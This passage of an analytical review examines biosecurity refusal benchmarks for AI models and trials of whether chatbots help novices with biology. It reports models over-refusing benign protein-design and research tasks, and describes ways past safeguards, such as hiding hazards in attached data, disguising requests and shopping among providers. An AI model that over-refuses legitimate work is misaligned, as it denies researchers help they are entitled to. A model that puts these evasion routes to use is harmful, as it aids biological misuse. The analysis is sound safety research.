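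The result shows that a system can become stricter without getting better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. Once it refuses everything in the risky class, a stricter setting can only add refusals of harmless requests. But Opus 4.5 had already refused all the dual-use prompts and all the controls, so the test could not detect an improvement. Anthropic blocks a safety margin to make evasion harder, and the test included no attempts at evasion, so it doesn't show whether Opus 4.7 became more resistant to disguised requests. Weidener and colleagues call the change "a calibration regression, not a safety improvement", which is a fair description only of how it handles straightforward requests.

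Anthropic's systems seem to react to the kind of task as well as the target. Across the four Claude models, the refusal rate for benign prompts was 10.1% when the task was to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% when it was to design an enzyme, though all the targets were ordinary human proteins. Changing the instruction that precedes the prompt made little difference to Opus 4.7, whose refusal rate moved by 5.6 percentage points across four alternative instructions. The rate for Amazon's Nova Pro moved by 86.7 points when the instruction was to refuse if in doubt. Weidener and colleagues take Opus 4.7's steady rate as a sign that a separate filter does most of the refusing on Anthropic's service. If so, J measures the performance of the whole service and is weak evidence about the underlying model's judgement.

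### Does refusing the dual-use prompts prevent harm?

The calculation of J counts every refused dual-use prompt as a success. Yet these prompts are written as legitimate research requests, and many could be genuine. In one group, the dual-use version asks for a protein that would bind to a bacterial toxin, which is a plausible first step towards an antidote, so refusing it may not protect anyone. If the dual-use prompts are regarded as harmless, a model that refuses all of them has made 47 mistakes.

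Weidener and colleagues also calculate J with the 15 control prompts in place of the dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 still comes first, with 0.970, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from 0.132 to 0.922. Gemini refused 96% of the control prompts and few of the others, so it does very well if a filter should stop only open requests for harm, but poorly if the filter should also stop research on dangerous targets. Opus 4.7 scores 0.234 on both versions because its low score comes from refusing benign prompts.

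Another weakness of the risk classes is that they come from lists of organisms and toxins, and a protein from a listed source isn't necessarily useful to an attacker. A filter that blocked every prompt naming a listed organism or toxin could score a perfect 1 on RefusalBench, even though it would block a vaccine researcher who named one and let through an attacker who left out the name.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial, hedged answers to 64% of the dual-use prompts, and nine of the 18 frontier models often did something similar. J counts a partial answer as help, whether it contains a usable procedure or only background. The researchers have not yet examined what information the partial answers revealed.

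All five authors work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company that builds research software and stands to gain if AI models refuse less. But they fixed the prompts and planned analyses before testing, and they published their code and data, so others can check the counts. They also counted dual-use refusals as successes, which favours strict models. The commercial interest matters more for how they interpret Opus 4.7's extra refusals.

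### Hazards hidden in the data

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), published in July, tests agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with software tools. Fourteen experts wrote the 107 tasks. The 61 Routine tasks are adapted from published research and often contain alarming vocabulary. The other 46, called Red-Team tasks, are fictional requests that sound ordinary but conceal a hazard in an attached file. A filter for suspicious names would fail this test. In one Red-Team task, the user wants help producing an unnamed protein, and only an analysis of the attached sequence would reveal that it is toxic.

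The researchers ran every task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that operates it. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for Red-Team tasks. The Routine rate was higher in nearly every combination, so a version of J calculated from these tasks would usually be negative. The two rates also rose together, with a correlation of 0.91, because systems that caught more of the hidden hazards did so mainly by refusing more tasks of both kinds.

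The design partly explains this result. The experts wrote the Red-Team tasks to avoid obvious warning signs, while the Routine tasks are full of them, so any filter that reacts to wording was bound to do badly. Real malicious requests may be clumsier. But attackers, unlike honest scientists, have a reason to disguise their requests, so a filter that works mainly on wording will tend to burden scientists more. Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that the Routine tasks carry some risk, and a developer could reasonably refuse some of them. Several of the paper's authors work for LatchBio, the data-analysis company that tested Fable 5.1, and have a commercial interest similar to that of RefusalBench's makers.

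Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model began to reason about the task. On the Routine tasks, the filter on GPT-5.5 blocked 40% and the model itself declined another 4%. The researchers also asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of performing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks, up from 13%. Wintermute and colleagues see promise in this, though they call the estimates preliminary because filters blocked so many of the attempts. But in one setup where GPT-5.5 acted as judge, the model itself also rejected 20% of the Routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked.

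### Why a refusal costs more in a pipeline

When a chatbot refuses a question, the user can rephrase it, look elsewhere or carry on without the answer. An automated research pipeline has fewer ways to recover. Weidener and colleagues describe a typical one for protein design, in which a language model directs other programs to predict a structure, generate a backbone, design a sequence and test the result in a simulation. Each step needs the output of the one before, so a refusal at the third step stops the pipeline and may waste the work of the first two. If the pipeline is running unattended, the stoppage may go unnoticed until the next morning.

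Even a modest refusal rate can therefore make long tasks unreliable. If models refused each of the four steps at the rates RefusalBench found for benign prompts, and refusals at different steps were independent, Grok 4.20 would finish the pipeline about 89% of the time, Opus 4.6 about 20%, and Opus 4.7 about 0.3%. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because a system that accepts the first step is likely to accept the next. In the extreme case, where the first decision determines all the others, Opus 4.6 would finish 67% of the time. Neither research group measured completion rates for whole pipelines, but Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark of protein-design agents in which three of six frontier models refused every task.

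The same arithmetic favours strict filters when an attacker uses an agent, because a malicious project that needs 20 steps has 20 chances of being stopped. But this helps only if the filter reacts to the malicious steps, and the Red-Team results suggest that it often won't when the hazard is in the data.

A fallback model can reduce the loss. Weidener and colleagues propose choosing the model for each step according to the task and its risk. This would allow many legitimate pipelines to finish, but an attacker could equally send each request to the model least likely to refuse it.

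### The case for narrow refusal

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, call that practice model shopping. Their paper, also from July, presents the three-tier benchmark that SecureBio uses to track refusals. They argue that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge could contribute to a catastrophe, and that developers should define this fraction precisely, withhold it from ordinary users and leave general biology open. Under their scheme, a model serving the general public should refuse the 398 prompts in the two riskier tiers and answer the other 144.

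RefusalBench ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Refusal rates for the 398 restricted prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 answered the fewest, at 76.3% and 78.7%, and the harmless prompts they refused were mostly on sensitive subjects such as virology.

Strict models score much better on BioTIER than on RefusalBench. Opus 4.7 refused 95.5% of the restricted prompts and 21.3% of the harmless ones, which gives a J of about 0.74, compared with 0.234 on RefusalBench. Grok 4.20's scores in May imply a J between 0.75 and 0.78, so its large lead over Opus 4.7 on RefusalBench nearly disappears. The choice of harmless prompts probably explains much of the difference. RefusalBench uses detailed protein-design tasks, while BioTIER covers 24 areas of biology, and its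 harmless prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than its restricted ones. Opus 4.7 would therefore be close to unusable for a protein engineer, even though it would answer most of a student's harmless questions.

BioTIER also includes a case where a system became stricter and better at telling restricted prompts from harmless ones. Between May and July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of restricted prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on the harmless prompts moved by no more than about two percentage points. Nearly all its refusals in July came from a filter outside the model that had produced none in May. Gemini missed more than half of the restricted prompts in May, whereas Opus 4.6 had no dangerous requests left to catch on RefusalBench. The two cases suggest that tightening a lenient system can block many more dangerous requests with little effect on harmless ones, and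 that the gains shrink as the system approaches complete refusal of dangerous requests.

A model can also be strict overall and still have a serious gap. The four strictest Claude models answered a large share of the prompts (up to 83%) on one of the highest-risk topics, and this topic accounted for more than 40% of their failures to refuse. Marshall and colleagues withhold the topic's name. The same models refused between a tenth and a quarter of the harmless prompts. Adding the missing topic to the classifier's rules would be a more direct and efficient way to close such a gap than lowering the threshold across all of biology. This is good evidence for the narrow approach, though that approach depends on someone having identified every dangerous topic in advance.

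Marshall and colleagues also point out that one company's refusals achieve little if a similarly capable model will answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts, and combining six models raised the total only to 388. Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct or detailed enough to use. Several AI firms fund SecureBio and helped to cover development costs, but according to the paper they had no role in the prompts or the analysis.

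### Who refuses, and what the refusals achieve

Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, examines how much of a system's selectivity comes from the AI provider and how much from any extra filter that a customer adds. The distinction matters because a request that the provider has refused never reaches the customer's filter. For each request, let *P* be 1 if the provider refuses and 0 if it doesn't, and let *D* be 1 if the customer's filter then steps in. Whether anything intervenes is given by:

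*I* = *P* + (1 − *P*) × *D*

The added filter can increase interventions but can't undo the provider's own refusals. Mahato, a researcher at New York University, measured how often providers refused 181 questions that a public dataset labels as legitimate biology. Anthropic's service refused 33.1% with Opus 4.8 and 32.0% with Sonnet 4.6, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. Mahato had set a limit of 20% for interventions on legitimate questions, so no added filter could have brought the two Claude models within it.

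Mahato then reran the RefusalBench prompts on Opus 4.5 with added filters. With the most selective of the three filters, the system refused all 47 dual-use prompts and 21 of the 47 benign ones, for a J of about 0.55. The filter contributed none of these refusals, and it had no chance to catch a dual-use prompt because Anthropic's own safeguards had already stopped them all. Weidener and colleagues had found a J of 0.671 for the same model, so the score can shift by more than 0.1 when the date, the instructions and the access route change.

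On 104 new pairs of prompts from another dataset, the provider refused 92 of the prompts labelled for refusal and 31 (about 30%) of their benign counterparts, so the system was clearly selective. Independent experts have not confirmed the labels in either dataset, so the results from both need caution.

Mahato uses "uplift" in the paper's title to mean changes in benchmark scores, not what a person can do with a model's help. A table of the paper's claims lists real-world outcomes as "Not measured", and Mahato concludes that the evidence does not support any claim of reduced biological risk. The other three benchmarks are limited in the same way because they record whether a system answered, not whether the answer would have helped anyone in a laboratory.

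## The 2025 wet-lab trial: does a chatbot help novices at the bench?

Sceptics of strict thresholds argue that a chatbot's text can't supply the practical skill that wet-lab work requires. The evidence for this bottleneck argument was mostly historical until the summer of 2025, when a research nonprofit called Active Site tested it. Active Site gave novices eight weeks in a laboratory and gave half of them access to the best chatbots then available.

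### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed

The standard historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult also tried to make biological weapons, and Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls this the most extensive non-government programme of its kind. It had money, scientifically trained members and access to the published literature, yet it never produced a working biological weapon. Rosenau's *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) asks why it failed despite "impressive resources" and dedicated personnel. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a detailed case study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also judges the biological programme a failure.

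Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, contrasted this with the cult's success in chemistry. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that a trained person can make a chemical weapon by following the recipe, but that with biology "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab".

This feel is part of tacit knowledge, which in Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* includes the muscle memory and sense memory that people acquire from a mentor at the bench. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, used the history of the American and Soviet weapons programmes to argue that success depended not only on gathering the right information and expertise but also on intangible factors that are hard to pass on. Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and security who has worked with her, has made a similar case. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley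 on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley discusses failures by well-resourced states and whether AI will remove the bottleneck.

Aum may instead have failed because it was unlucky and badly run. A secretive sect may choose its scientists for their devotion, cut them off from colleagues who could correct them and discourage them from reporting bad news. With better management or luck, the same people might have succeeded. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account allows for part of this explanation, since the subtitle of her later book lists both organisation and expertise as challenges for weapons developers.

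A chatbot might have helped Aum's staff a lot if they misdiagnosed their mistakes and had nobody to ask, but it would have done little for them if they lacked hands-on skill. One failed programme can't show which explanation is right.

Tacit knowledge may also be easier to pass on than it was in the 1990s. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already partly eroded some aspects of it. People can now watch videos of procedures they once had to learn in someone's laboratory.

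### 153 novices and a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, four-fifths of them undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the frontier models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. Before the assignment, everyone received four hours of training in using chatbots, so that the groups started out equally familiar with them.

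Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 sessions of four hours. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together they model the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers designed the tasks so that their products didn't combine into anything dangerous. They told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

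The trial had a stronger design than earlier wet-lab studies, which Hong and colleagues note were rare and either short or limited to about ten people. They registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The advisory board included Vogel and a representative from each of two funders, one of them the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

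The models had no safety classifiers enabled. Parry, Williams and colleagues say more narrowly, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, that some relevant models had their biosecurity safeguards removed. The two descriptions are compatible if the other models had no such safeguards to begin with. Either way, filters can't explain a poor result, as they could have if the researchers had used the public versions.

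### What the novices achieved

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Nine people completed all three, four with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). A difference of one person in groups of this size could easily be due to chance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

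| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The group with models did better at four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive. If the models had no effect, a gap at least that large in their favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the 5% limit the researchers had set for significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant: 79.7% of those with models succeeded, against 62.5% of those without. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

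Hong and colleagues conclude that access to models improved performance on this task, which is a little stronger than the data support. Leaving out people who dropped out or missed sessions weakens the protection that random assignment gives against bias. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the models had no effect, four independent tests at a 5% threshold would still produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time.

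They also broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. (The figure in Active Site's own summary is 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are sequential. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has already completed the first four, so an early lead is counted again at later steps. Still, the result suggests that the models helped people start tasks they would otherwise have put off or abandoned.

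The results surprised most people who had tried to predict them. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts before the results were known. The group's median prediction for the core tasks was 27% success with models and 12% without. The 17 virologists were furthest off, predicting 40% and 30%. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 16% and 8%.

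### What an interval that includes 1 can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few for the main comparison to show much about the size of any effect. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pools the data from all five tasks and allows for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that people with chatbots were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as those without, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

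A ratio of 1 would mean that chatbots made no difference. The interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no effect, but also with a 26% drop in the success rate or a rate more than two and a half times as high. The interval is therefore not evidence that chatbots had no effect. The same statistical model gives about an 85% probability that chatbots helped at least somewhat.

The upper end of the interval is more informative, because it makes a fivefold or tenfold improvement on a typical task very unlikely, at least for the average novice using mid-2025 models. Some people had worried about effects of that size after chatbots outscored experts on virology tests. In a post published by METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's authors says that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

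A chatbot could still double novices' success rate. For the three core tasks together, the statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The forecasters' median predictions of 27% with a chatbot and 12% without one imply a ratio of 2.25, which lies inside that interval. So the trial contradicted the success rates they predicted but did not exclude the relative advantage they expected.

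The result is clearer in absolute terms. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, a gap of about 22 percentage points. Based on a rough calculation from the nine successes, the largest plausible gain is about 7 points. Few novices could have completed these tasks in eight weeks, with or without a chatbot.

The absolute rates show that most novices still can't do this work, but estimating how much chatbots add to the risk from novices requires the ratio. If a thousand people attempted something with a 1% chance of success, doubling the chance would add ten successes, even though 98% would still fail. The trial was too small to detect such a change reliably. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success at the core tasks.

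### Missing skill or wrong advice?

The low success rates fit the bottleneck argument, but the pattern across tasks fits it less well. If text can't convey manual skill, chatbots should help most with planning and least with physical work. But the largest gain was in keeping cells alive, which depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The group with models did worse only on DNA assembly, which begins with a problem solved on a computer.

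More than half of the internet-only group also kept cells alive without a mentor. Hong and colleagues say this was much higher than anticipated, although their planning calculation had assumed 53%. The result suggests that novices can learn at least some of the skill from public sources. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which supports Revill and Jefferson's argument. Video may carry much of the tacit knowledge that text leaves out.

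Many participants also received bad advice. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Novices have difficulty spotting such errors. The same article quotes the microbiologist Michael Imperiale on how hard it is to get from theory to practice in virology. Such work requires the ability to work out why an experiment has failed, which people can't learn from a textbook alone.

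*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents an analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND of the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. The analysis covered the DNA task, for which participants had to choose the right materials before doing any bench work. In the original data, 56 of the 77 participants with access to LLMs had requested the correct materials, but only 12 completed the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle.

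Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong materials and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded (41%). Based on the original count of 56, the rate would have been 21%.

The reanalysis weakens but does not refute the claim that a lack of skill held the novices back. More than half of the people with a workable plan still failed. Their 41% success rate may also overstate how well everyone else would have done with such a plan, because people who spotted the right plan were probably more capable to begin with. If better advice had nonetheless given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 32% of the group with models would have completed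 the task, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. On that optimistic assumption, the models' mistakes hid a substantial benefit.

Participants with chatbots sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but heavier users were no more likely to succeed at keeping cells alive. Two-fifths of the chatbot group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a chatbot diagnose a problem. Over the eight weeks, this group became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while participants without chatbots grew more convinced that they were missing out.

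### What the trial implies for strict thresholds

Because the classifiers were off, the trial measured the help that a classifier could block, not how well a classifier works. Most of that help was borderline content, because the participants asked about ordinary laboratory methods and harmless materials. A classifier limited to plainly dangerous requests would probably have allowed nearly all of it, while Claude Fable 5's launch setting would probably have blocked most of it.

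Comparing the two groups therefore roughly compares a lenient setting with a very strict one. The strict condition made no detectable difference to novices on the main outcome. The comparison probably exaggerates how much a strict threshold can do, because the internet-only group had no chatbot at all, while someone blocked by Fable 5 can still use its fallback model and other companies' chatbots.

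The trial supports the sceptics on two of the conditions that must hold for a strict setting to prevent an attack. The internet was a fairly good substitute for a chatbot, and most people failed at the remaining work even with every answer a chatbot could give. For a novice using a model from mid-2025, the expected benefit of blocking questions about ordinary laboratory methods looks small.

The trial also left out several stages of an attack, most of which would lower a novice's chances. Participants had a laboratory and materials ready for them. They did simplified versions of the tasks and did not have to combine them into one project. Hong and colleagues caution that their results don't show that anyone could set up a laboratory or complete a full project alone. But a determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help.

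Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, makes the sceptical case by multiplying probabilities. If a weapon takes seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, all seven will work less than 1% of the time. Olvera argues that help with a few steps can't raise those odds much, because AI mainly assists with research and planning, while most of the difficult steps are physical.

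Because the chances multiply, a modest improvement can also matter if it applies to every step. If each chance rises from 50% to 71%, in line with the trial's central estimate of 1.42, the chain succeeds about 9% of the time, nearly 12 times as often. If only two of the seven steps improve, the overall chance roughly doubles, to about 1.6%. The dispute therefore depends on how many steps a chatbot helps with. The trial covers only a few of them, and its estimate for each is too uncertain to show which case is more realistic.

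### Newer models and more skilled attackers

The models in the trial are now old. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and received GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Anthropic adopted the strict setting in 2026 because of what it believed a much newer model could do. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could contribute.

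Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants, and that the older models handled poorly written prompts much worse. Both findings suggest that a repeat of the trial could find more uplift. But they come from checking the models' advice, so they don't show what a person would achieve with it. In a separate study, chatbots helped novices a great deal with computer-based biology tasks, but the 2025 trial shows that little of such an advantage may carry over to the laboratory.

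Nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models. After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected about 7% of the group with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They had greatly overestimated the completion rate in the first trial and may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues point out that AI systems' test scores have been exceeding most forecasters' near-term expectations.

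If a new trial found 25% success with models and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold advantage in the laboratory would thus roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because an outbreak also depends on intentions, materials and much else that the trial didn't cover.

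Novices may be the wrong people to test. David Manheim, who founded an organisation that works on long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The article adds that those who do rarely have the expertise to build a biological weapon. But someone who already has laboratory skill doesn't face the same obstacle, and could recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and carry out the advice. The researchers Anthropic banned in 2026 had such skill, whatever their intentions were.

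The post published by METR similarly notes that the trial tested only one kind of threat, a novice learning to do wet-lab work. Trials of expert teams working on new designs will be much harder to run, and the author wants researchers to start piloting them now. Finding experienced staff and enough time is apparently harder than finding money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark did, but a trial takes many weeks, and a company may have only days between finishing a model and deciding how to release it.

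The author therefore advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Good classifiers take months to develop, and early use helps developers reduce false positives. This is a reason to have a classifier ready, but not necessarily to launch it at its strictest setting. In the same post, the author notes that a company can tighten a closed model's safeguards after release, and that a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. A company that thinks one early misuse could be catastrophic would find that risk hard to accept.

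### Laboratories that need fewer hands

The bottleneck argument depends on the attacker, or someone working for the attacker, having to do the physical work. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and machines carry out the experiments. If a chatbot can write those instructions and interpret the results, the machines can act on its output directly, without anyone having to learn a manual skill. Withholding that output would then be more valuable.

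In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a system of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that the model can propose experiments, run them through laboratory automation, and use the results to choose the next ones. The aim was to lower the cost of making proteins with cellular machinery outside living cells. In the companies' preprint, Shetty and co-authors report a 40% lower cost per gram than the previous best and a 27% higher yield. These figures are self-reported.

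*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports more than 36,000 experiments, far more than a person could do by hand in a few months. An automated system that can run so many trials doesn't need to get its first attempt right. Active Site's novices could also try as often as they liked, but each attempt took hours or days, and they often couldn't tell what had gone wrong.

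Even so, this is weak evidence that automation has removed the bottleneck. Buntz's headline credits a team of scientists as well as GPT-5, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations "significant". The system improved a known process whose success machines can measure as a number. It didn't have to keep cells alive or work out why a virus had failed to grow. The companies also weren't testing whether a novice could use the system, and professionals had built the laboratory around the model.

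An attacker would also need access to a cloud laboratory, which gives defenders another place to stop an attack. The laboratory's operator can check who the customers are, inspect what they order and refuse to run an experiment. This protection depends on the operator recognising a dangerous request, as a classifier must, but the operator has the advantage of knowing which materials the customer wants to use. An attacker who bought the machines would avoid the operator, but would need the money and skill to set them up and keep them running.

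## The novice study on computer-based biology: is it all in the literature already?

Besides the argument about laboratory skill, sceptics of strict thresholds can argue that the facts a classifier withholds are already public. This assumes that every fact an attacker needs is in some paper or textbook, and that a determined person with an internet connection can find it there. If both assumptions are true, blocking the same facts in a chatbot makes the attacker's work less convenient but no less feasible.

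A study published in February 2026 tested the second premise directly. One group of novices had internet access, another had internet access plus chatbots, and both worked on the same problems. The novices with chatbots did much better.

### Public knowledge and usable knowledge

A fact can be public and still be useless to someone. To use it, they have to find the right paper, choose it over outdated or mistaken ones, combine the fact with others from elsewhere, and notice when it doesn't apply to their case. A trained virologist does much of this by habit, but a novice may not know which words to search for. One participant in the 2026 study, who had only the internet, wrote that the available sources were "far too complex for me to understand".

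Even if a determined person would eventually manage all this without a chatbot, as a sceptic might argue, the time saved could matter, because a project that takes three years instead of one gives the attacker more chances to give up or get caught. But saving time would be a much weaker reason for blocking large parts of biology than providing a capability the attacker could not get any other way.

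The first premise is also doubtful, because papers and textbooks leave out much tacit knowledge. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* separates the common benchmarks by whether they test this knowledge. LAB-Bench builds on published information, and another benchmark tests hazardous knowledge of the kind found in textbooks, while the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) targets tacit knowledge. Language models learn largely from text, so if they do well on the VCT, much of this knowledge must be recoverable from written sources in some form. But it may be scattered across too many sources for any novice to assemble.

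### Novices with and without chatbots

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 57 people with little or no training in biology. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Forty-seven had a background in science or technology, and the other 10 came mostly from fields such as English, film and sociology. Some participants could use only the internet, while others could also use several frontier models from mid-2025, most often Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

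Participants worked through ten tasks from eight benchmarks, with time limits from 1.5 hours for a short question to 13 hours for a long planning exercise. Every 30 minutes they recorded their best answer and how confident they were in it. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The abstract's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The ratio of the two accuracy figures is about 3.5.

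| Task set | What it tests | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving practical problems in virology | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical questions about work with pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| ABC-Bench, task with the largest gap | Programming for biology | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | Planning a long project, with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |

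The gap was not equally large everywhere. On another of the three ABC-Bench tasks, neither group scored any points.

Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. On the VCT, for example, the novices averaged 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The conditions favored the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and no AI. The VCT is deliberately difficult. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped write its 322 questions. Chow, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, reports that virologists averaged only 22.1%, and a novice who beats that score has not acquired a virologist's general competence.

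The change in scores over time is more relevant to the argument that the information is already in the literature. As the hours passed, the internet-only group's scores barely moved on most benchmarks, while the scores of the group with models tended to rise. If determination were enough, the internet-only group should have caught up.

The novice study is good evidence that a few hours with the internet don't make public biology usable to a novice, but weak evidence about whether months would. Participants earned an hourly wage, had no personal stake in the answers and could stop once they had made no progress since the last half-hour check. One internet-only participant watched an entire video course to understand a standard piece of software, and a motivated person could take many such courses.

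The sample has weaknesses too. Ten people supplied all the answers to the short-question benchmarks, so a few unusual individuals could have shifted those scores. Scale AI led the research, and its own account of the study, *LLM Novice Uplift*, adds that some participants had experience of evaluating and prompting language models. They may have got more out of the chatbots than a typical novice would.

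The UK government's AI Security Institute reports a similar effect from a separate test in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Non-experts tried to write a virology laboratory protocol, and those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* presents this as "almost five times more likely", which again confuses odds with probability. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for instance, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

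The results of two tests with internet-only control groups therefore agree. The 2023 experiment found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model, but it used much older models and measured whole plans instead of separate questions.

### When both groups had the right paper

Long-Form Virology is the exception in the table. The researchers gave both groups the main scientific paper on the method and up to two hours to study it. The internet-only group then averaged 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper changed the task from finding literature to interpreting it.

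Much of a chatbot's value to novices may lie in finding and selecting the right source. This partly supports the sceptics, because people with some technical background could apply a specialist paper about as well without a chatbot as with one. But somebody had to choose that paper for them, and the sceptics take that step for granted when they argue that the information is already in the literature.

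The models' safeguards may also partly explain the lack of a gap. When the researchers gave the same task to four models with no human involved, two refused most or all of the prompts. Refusals may also have held back the participants who relied on models. The study can't separate the two explanations, because the task had 15 participants and the researchers didn't run a version without the paper.

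### What participants said about safeguards

According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite safeguards. That is a stronger claim than the data support. After each task, participants wrote a free-text reflection, and the suggested questions covered frustrating or misleading answers but not safeguards. A language model then searched the reflections for complaints about refusals and safety filters. The 89.6% figure counts every participant for whom it found none, including anyone who met a refusal but didn't write about it.

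The percentage isn't a share of 57 separate people either. The figures for this group in the study's table all fit a total of 77, of which 69 had no complaint. That total is larger than the number of participants, so the researchers probably counted some people more than once, perhaps once for each benchmark.

The same table has an entry labelled "LLM refusal", at 24.7% for the group with models and 22.1% for the internet-only group. The first figure seems to contradict the low rate of complaints, but the internet-only group had no models to refuse them, so the entry may instead record the analysing model's own refusals to process a note.

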